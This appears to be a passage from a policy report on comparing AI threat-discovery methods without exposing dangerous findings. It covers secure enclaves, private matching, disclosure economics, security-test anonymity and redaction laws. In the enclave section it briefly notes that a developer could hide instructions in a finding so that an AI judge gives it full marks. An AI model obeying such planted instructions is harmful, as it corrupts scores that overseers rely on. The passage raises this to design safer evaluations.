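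Private matching can also allow for small disagreements in coding. For some controlled sequences, SecureDNA's database includes up to 10 million altered versions that would probably still work. Similarly, one team could submit each finding along with every code that differs from it in one field. With six fields and 19 other options in each, that makes 1 + 6 × 19 = 115 codes per finding, or 2,760 for a list of 24. If the teams agree on each field 90% of the time, the scorer would detect 89% of real matches instead of 53%. But she would also get more false matches, because a pathway that reveals a member's borrowing history might differ in only one field from one that reveals the member's home address.

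### Scoring inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, avoids the need for codes. It is a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software inside, using a key that depends on secrets the manufacturer built in. Two developers can check this signature to confirm that the enclave contains the scoring program they agreed on, then upload their findings. The program releases only the scores.

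The program can read the findings in full, so it could use a language model to match pathways that are worded differently. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that already runs language models in this way and lets outsiders check which versions of the model and its instructions the service has approved.

In *Double Blind Evals*, published in November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues tested an enclave on Google's cloud with a commercial AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a set of private safety prompts. Google kept the model secret from AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, and AVERI kept the prompts secret from Google. The prompts came from a reserve that nobody had run on a model. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of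 a dataset.

Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that some trust was still required. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with public components would have taken too much work. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to check that it matched the published source. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. In a comparison of threat-discovery methods, the developers should therefore use a cloud company that has no method in the trial.

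Even with the enclave, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and assessed them themselves. If specialists have to read harm pathways to score them, the findings must leave the enclave, and the scorer still needs cleared staff and a secure building.

A language model could do the judging inside the enclave, but nobody would see its mistakes. A developer could even hide instructions in a finding to make the model give it full marks. The scores can also leak information. If a developer reruns the comparison without one of its findings and the overlap falls from nine to eight, it learns that the rival had found the same threat. Bricman describes a similar attack on tests that reveal only a total. The scoring program should therefore accept each list once and then shut down.

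*Attestable Audits* (2025) also applies enclaves to AI safety benchmarks. Larger models will be harder to test this way because they run on many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that results from an enclave on one chip may not give auditors enough information. Trask and colleagues used a single chip and plan to extend their system to clusters. They say legal agreements and code review currently take more effort than the computing.

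### Whether a finding is true, new or severe

None of these techniques can show that a finding is true, new or severe. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their hashes could be empty. Private matching can show that two teams reported the same threat, but both may be wrong. An enclave can prove that a program gave a finding five points for severity, but not that the score is correct.

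Anthropic's ledger shows how much work these questions take even in software, where testers can often reproduce a flaw:

| Question | Who could answer it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flaw real? | Outside security firms that tried to reproduce it | Yes for 6,009 of 6,376 findings |
| Is it new? | Anyone who compared the report with earlier patches | Maintainers had patched at least 18 before Anthropic reported them |
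| Is it severe? | The software's maintainers | They rated 51.3% critical or high, while Claude rated 91.5% that way |

The first row comes from Anthropic's figures for November. The other two come from a September check by Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. His check covered only findings with the necessary information. The security firms agreed with Claude much more often than the maintainers did, giving exactly the same severity rating to 88% of the 1,868 findings in Anthropic's comparison.

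The 18 earlier patches don't show that Claude copied anyone's work, because it may have found the flaws before the maintainers did. A commitment with an independently recorded date could settle whether it did. But the commitment could not show that nobody else knew about the flaws, since a rival or a spy agency might have found them years earlier and said nothing.

The number of hashes can overstate the number of distinct flaws, because two reports of the same flaw have unrelated hashes. In November Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws, partly because many turned out to be duplicates of its own findings. Outsiders could not have spotted those duplicates in the ledger.

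## How confidentiality can shelter weak methods

Commitments, private matching and enclaves help only when developers agree to a comparison. A developer can refuse by saying that its findings are too dangerous to discuss. This may be true, but a developer with a weak method can say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell which is the case without seeing the findings. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, mostly by asking when a company will publish bad news about itself.

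### Why silence should look bad, and why it often doesn't

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers that staying silent about quality should protect almost nobody. Suppose a fair test would give each method a quality score, that the scores range evenly from 0 to 1, and that every developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. If only developers above 0.9 publish, readers will rate the silent ones at their average, 0.45. Any silent developer with a higher score would then do better by publishing. Once those developers publish, the average of the rest falls to about 0.23, so more of them have a reason to publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

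Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains two ways disclosure can stop before every developer has published. One is a cost of publishing, which Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 is enough to keep some developers silent. Suppose quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, publishing has a cost c, and a developer with score T gains nothing from publishing. Developers below T stay silent, and their average score is T/2, so silence is worth T/2. At the threshold, this equals the value of publishing, T − c, so T = 2c. If the cost of preparing a safe version of the results is equivalent to 0.1 points of quality, the weakest fifth of developers stay silent. If it is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

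Smith mentions a common criticism of this model, that it assumes the cost is the same for every company. In a hazardous field, the cost probably rises with quality, because better methods tend to produce more dangerous findings. Alfred Wagenhofer studied a related case in 1990, in which good news about a company can prompt someone else to act against it. He found that sometimes only companies with middling news publish. If that someone else is an attacker, the developers who stay silent may include both the best and the worst.

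The second explanation comes from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985). Dye asked why managers withhold forecasts that would change the company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, investors can't be sure that a silent manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Smith notes that the model also covers managers who have information but can't credibly convey it. A developer whose findings are a real information hazard may be in that position.

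### A worked model

Suppose a share p of developers truly cannot publish, and that their methods are of average quality, 0.5. The other developers are free to publish, and their scores range evenly from 0 to 1. As before, free developers below some threshold T stay silent. Readers can't tell them from the barred developers, so they give every silent developer the average score of the whole silent group:

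(p × 1/2 + (1 − p)T × T/2) / (p + (1 − p)T)

A free developer exactly at the threshold gets the same rating whether it publishes or not, so this average must equal T. Multiplying out gives

(1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0

and the positive solution is

T = √p / (1 + √p)

If a quarter of developers can't publish, √p is 0.5 and T is 1/3. Out of 100 developers, 25 are barred and 75 are free to publish. The weakest 25 of the free developers stay silent and the other 50 publish. Readers rate each of the 50 silent developers at 0.33, although the free ones average 0.17 and the barred ones 0.5. On average, readers therefore overrate the weak developers by as much as they underrate the barred ones.

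The barred developers may well be better than average, because danger tends to rise with quality. If their average quality is 0.8, the last term of the equation changes from p to 1.6p. The threshold for p = 0.25 then rises to about 0.47, so 35 of the 75 free developers can hide.

| Developers who truly can't publish | Free developers who stay silent, if the barred ones average 0.5 | If the barred ones average 0.8 |
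|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 12% |
| 4% | 17% | 22% |
| 25% | 33% | 47% |
| 50% | 41% | 61% |

Even if only one developer in 100 has findings too dangerous to publish, about nine others can hide weak methods by giving the same reason for not publishing.

These numbers depend on how readers interpret silence. In the model, readers know p and work out the average correctly. If they instead assume that a silent developer is average, half of the free developers will stay silent. If they treat silence as proof of a worthless method, all the free developers will publish, but the barred ones will be rated zero even though they acted responsibly.

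The model also assumes that developers know how good their methods are. Many probably don't, because they have never run a fair comparison, and this gives them another innocent reason for silence. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, stresses a further assumption, that others can verify what a manager announces. Publishing only "our method found 24 serious threats" proves nothing, so where findings are too dangerous to publish, the model applies only if a trusted scorer checks the results.

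Developers may also care about more than their current rating. Smith points out that managers often publish bad news, which these models can't explain. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later.

The assumption that a barred developer can publish nothing is the easiest to change. A harm pathway may be too dangerous to publish even when the number of valid pathways the method found is not. If a third-party scorer can safely publish that number, barred developers can prove the quality of their methods, and developers with weak methods can no longer use confidentiality to hide the weakness. In some cases, even the number will be too dangerous to publish.

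### How much AI companies publish about their risk models

To show that weak developers hide behind confidentiality, a researcher would need to know both which developers stayed silent and how good their methods were. There is some evidence about which AI companies stayed silent. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company models every type of risk it has identified and publishes the models, with potentially dangerous information redacted.

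| Score on publishing risk models | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Meta, xAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| 10% | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver |
| 0% | Microsoft |

On their scale, 50% means a framework addresses the criterion moderately well and 10% means it barely acknowledges it. The criterion allows redaction, so a company doesn't lose marks for leaving out a dangerous step. xAI's framework, for example, breaks the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps, which suggests other companies could publish at least an outline.

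A company could score 0% because it never made a risk model or because it made an excellent one and kept it secret, so the low scores don't show that the companies have weak methods. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they also gave no credit for risk models published elsewhere. They acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices might score lower than one with weaker practices and clearer documents, and that telling the two apart would require independent audits.

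A company's score for publishing risk models was also a poor guide to its other commitments. xAI shared the top score for publishing risk models but scored the lowest of the 12 companies on planned safeguards, at 5%. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, but scored only 25% for publishing risk models. Anthropic has since replaced the framework the researchers graded.

Research on ordinary companies has run into the same difficulty with motives. Smith cites studies showing that companies frequently redact contracts they must file with the American financial regulator, and that some withhold the results of individual divisions. The researchers who studied the withheld results suggested that managers may be protecting secrets from competitors or protecting themselves from their own shareholders. Outsiders cannot tell which from the omission alone.

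### Database licences that forbid publishing benchmarks

The software industry offers an example of secrecy that has nothing to do with public safety. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, compared the speed of several database systems, and Oracle's did badly. DeWitt told eWeek, a technology magazine, that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of his department and demanded that the university fire him. The university kept him, but Oracle then added a term to its licence that prohibited users from publishing benchmarks. Most other database companies copied the term, which is now called a DeWitt clause.

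Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) blames DeWitt clauses for the many published benchmarks that compare systems without naming them. The company was announcing that it had dropped its own clause, so it had an interest in making its competitors look secretive. Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking*, a post on PlanetScale's blog, that PlanetScale, another database company, has also had such a clause.

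Oracle's reaction to a bad result fits the theory well, although the account of the phone call comes only from DeWitt. The spread of the clause fits less well, because under the simple model the makers of the fastest databases should have refused to adopt it so that their customers could publish good results. DeWitt recalled that IBM never used one, but nearly everyone else did, including companies that presumably had good products. Once a clause is standard, its presence in a licence is weak evidence about the product.

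Companies also have a fair reason to worry about other people's benchmarks. Dicken, who argues for publishing them, says the result depends on the size of the data, the type of work, the settings and the cost. A competitor could choose the combination that makes a rival look slowest. Similarly, an untrained analyst could run a threat-discovery method such as STPA badly and publish the result as a failure of the method. A developer could reasonably insist on competent analysts and a chance to correct errors. Some software licences go further and require the vendor's written approval before anyone publishes a benchmark, which lets the vendor approve only the flattering ones.

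### Anonymous products in security tests

Tests of security software provide better evidence because testers sometimes publish the scores of companies that chose to hide their names. AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention & Response (EPR) Test 2023* put 12 products that protect company computers through 50 simulated attacks. Eight vendors took the option to remain anonymous, but AV-Comparatives still published their products' results with everyone else's, under labels such as "Vendor A".

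| | Four named products | Eight anonymous products |
|---|---|---|
| Average response score | 97.8% | 90.8% |
| Range of response scores | 96.0% to 99.0% | 75.3% to 98.3% |
| Estimated cost per computer over five years | $1,139 to $1,776 | $2,081 to $9,729 |

The response score measures how well a product stopped or reported the attacks. The total cost includes the price, the expected losses from attacks that got through, and the expense of false alarms and delays. Every named product had a lower total cost than every anonymous one. If four of the 12 vendors had revealed their names at random, the chance of their having the four lowest costs would have been 1 in 495.

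This is close to the pattern the model predicts, with a clear threshold between the vendors that revealed themselves and those that stayed anonymous. It also shows why a single measure can mislead. Response scores alone could make Vendor E's anonymity puzzling, since its score of 98.3% was better than those of two named products. But its false alarms and delays gave it the second-highest cost.

The test results don't show why any particular vendor stayed anonymous. Some may have had a policy against taking part by name, whatever the result. A customer who can't find a product among the four names doesn't know whether it is Vendor G, which scored 75.3%, or a product that AV-Comparatives never tested. Untested products therefore help conceal the anonymous vendors, just as managers who have no forecast help conceal managers who are withholding a bad one.

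### When the developer is right to object

A legal dispute over another security test shows the danger of treating an attempt to suppress results as an admission that they are accurate. In February 2017, the testing company NSS Labs was preparing to publish a comparison that gave a poor grade to CrowdStrike's product Falcon. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* reports that CrowdStrike went to court on 10 February to stop it. On 13 February a judge refused to block publication, and NSS Labs published the comparison the next day. CrowdStrike had argued that the testing was faulty and that publication would misuse its trade secrets, according to The Global Legal Post's *Cybersecurity firms in antitrust spat over product testing practices*.

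An outsider could easily have suspected CrowdStrike of hiding a weak product. But Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that NSS Labs retracted the results two years later as part of a settlement. According to the technology news site TechTarget, NSS Labs also admitted that the results were incomplete and apologised. The retraction doesn't prove that Falcon was a good product in 2017. The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the retraction came from the evidence and how much from the bargaining.

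In September 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, two other security companies and an industry body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. According to TechTarget, NSS Labs accused the vendors of using restrictive licences to stop it from legally buying their products for public tests. NSS Labs also objected to a draft standard that would have required testers to tell vendors in advance how they would test the products. It compared this to handing out the answers before an exam. The industry body denied the claims. NSS Labs (2019) announced in December that it had dropped the case, so the court never ruled on them.

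Advance notice of a test can help a vendor cheat, but it can also help the vendor catch a mistake in the test before the results mislead anyone. A scorer comparing threat-discovery methods can keep most of that benefit and limit cheating by publishing the rules early and keeping the AI systems secret until the test begins. A challenge period before publication also lets a developer raise a real objection without going to court.

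### Agreeing to publication before the results are known

A developer that promises to publish before it knows its result can't later decide that the result is too sensitive. The difficulty is getting it to promise. In the example with a threshold of 1/3, a free developer that doesn't yet know its quality can expect a rating of 0.5 if it commits to publishing. If it tests its method privately first, it can publish a score above 1/3 and otherwise stay silent and receive 1/3. Its expected rating is then

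1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9, or about 0.56

The first term covers the one-in-three chance of a score below the threshold, and the second covers the two-in-three chance of a score above it, where the average is 2/3. The option of staying silent is therefore worth about 0.06 points, so the scorer has to offer something worth more than that. Smith notes that if publication is costly, companies would even prefer to commit in advance to never publishing.

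Few developers are therefore likely to volunteer. Stelling and colleagues checked the 12 companies' safety frameworks for a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and all 12 scored 0%. A company may still make this promise in a contract with an evaluator, but the public can't see it and so can't rely on it.

Funders are in a better position to insist on comparisons. A foundation or government agency that pays for a new threat-discovery method could require its developer to enter a comparison within two years and let the score be published. The developer would agree before the method existed, when it had no bad result to hide. Two established developers could also each agree to publish their scores if the other does. This removes the fear of being the only one to look bad, but it won't persuade a developer that expects to lose.

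Any such agreement needs an exception for unexpectedly dangerous findings. The exception should let the developer withhold the finding but not the score. If the developer believes that even the score is dangerous, someone else should decide whether to withhold it.

### Naming anonymous entrants later

A scorer could also let developers enter anonymously and name them after a fixed period, such as a year. This gives a developer with a poor score time to improve. Suppose its method scores 0.1 and it expects to reach 0.4 within the year. If the scorer retests the method and publishes both scores with the developer's name, the developer ends up with a better rating than the 0.33 it would get by not entering. A developer with a poor score that expects no improvement would still not enter.

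AV-Comparatives gave all the vendors details of the attacks their products had missed, so that they could fix the problems. A scorer comparing threat-discovery methods would have to be more careful, because a threat that one method missed may be one that a rival developer found and wants to keep secret. The scorer could tell a developer which kinds of threat their method missed without revealing the pathways.

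The delay has to be long enough for developers to improve and short enough for the result to matter. The scorer has to fix the date at the start, because if developers can ask for an extension on grounds of danger, those with weak methods will ask too.

### Certifying that a redaction is about danger

Developers with weak methods can hide behind confidentiality only because readers can't tell them from developers with a real hazard. An outside certifier could separate the two groups by examining the withheld material and confirming that publishing it would be dangerous. A developer without a certificate could then no longer credibly cite danger as its reason for withholding results, so it would again be under pressure to disclose them.

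The certifier doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier example of 100 developers, 25 can't publish and average 0.5, and 25 of the others hide among them. If the certifier approved every genuine case and wrongly approved one in ten of the applicants that are free to publish, only three or four of those developers would stay hidden. Readers would then rate a certified developer at about 0.47 instead of 0.33, so honest developers would gain as well.

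A lenient certifier would achieve much less. If it wrongly approved eight in ten unnecessary redactions, 21 free developers could still hide. One reason to expect leniency is that an official who allows a dangerous publication may face public blame, while one who approves an unnecessary redaction probably won't. A second certifier could re-examine a random sample of approvals and publish the error rate.

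The certifier should also decide separately whether each part of a report can be withheld. A certificate for the harm pathways doesn't justify withholding the number of false alarms, the hours of work or the names of the judges. It also doesn't mean that the method is good. A bad method can find one dangerous pathway by chance, and a developer might then advertise the certificate as a mark of quality.

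### Redaction duties in law

California's SB 53 already requires developers to justify redactions in the documents it makes them publish. They may remove material if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a redacted passage was really dangerous. But no outside body has to approve a redaction before publication, and because developers need only describe a redaction as far as the reason for it allows, the description can be very vague.

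The law also allows redactions for commercial reasons, as does New York's RAISE Act. This is reasonable, since a company shouldn't have to give its rivals a valuable procedure, but readers need to know which reason applies. A company could say that it removed 12 passages for public safety and three to protect trade secrets without helping an attacker much.

The European Union's code of practice relies more on officials. Its signatories give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks, they also publish summaries that leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office can therefore compare the summary with the fuller document, although the public can't.

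None of these three sets of rules requires a company to compare its threat-discovery method with another. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million under SB 53 for violating its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is unclear. A company that promised very little in its framework would be less likely to violate it.

### Participation and accountability

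Strict rules about naming can make the public record less accurate if they drive weak entrants away. Suppose AV-Comparatives had required every vendor to be named in 2023, and the eight anonymous vendors had refused to take part. Readers would have seen four products with an average response score of 97.8%. With the anonymous products included, the average was 93.1%, and readers could see that one product scored only 75.3%, though not which one.

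AV-Comparatives preferred openness and urged the eight vendors to reconsider in *4 out of 12 Cybersecurity Leaders Shine*, a press release about the 2023 test. A year later, it announced in *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2024* (2024) that in future only vendors that failed to earn its certificate could remain anonymous.

The new rule was in force for AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025). Twelve products took part again, so the rule didn't reduce the number of entrants. Ten earned the certificate and appeared by name, and the two that failed chose anonymity. The lowest response score rose from 75.3% in 2023 to 89.7% in 2025. The weakest products may have improved, or the rule may have led their vendors to stay away. Outsiders can't tell which, because AV-Comparatives has kept Vendor G's name secret.

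A comparison of threat-discovery methods would probably have few entrants, which makes it harder to decide whether to let developers enter anonymously. If only four developers take part and two use their names, people in the field may easily guess the other two, so anonymity would do little to protect them. Losing one entrant would also remove a quarter of the evidence. AI companies that use these methods could give developers more reason to enter by refusing to adopt any method that hasn't been through an independent comparison. A small developer with a good method might then need help with the cost of entering, or the rule would exclude its method along with the weak ones.
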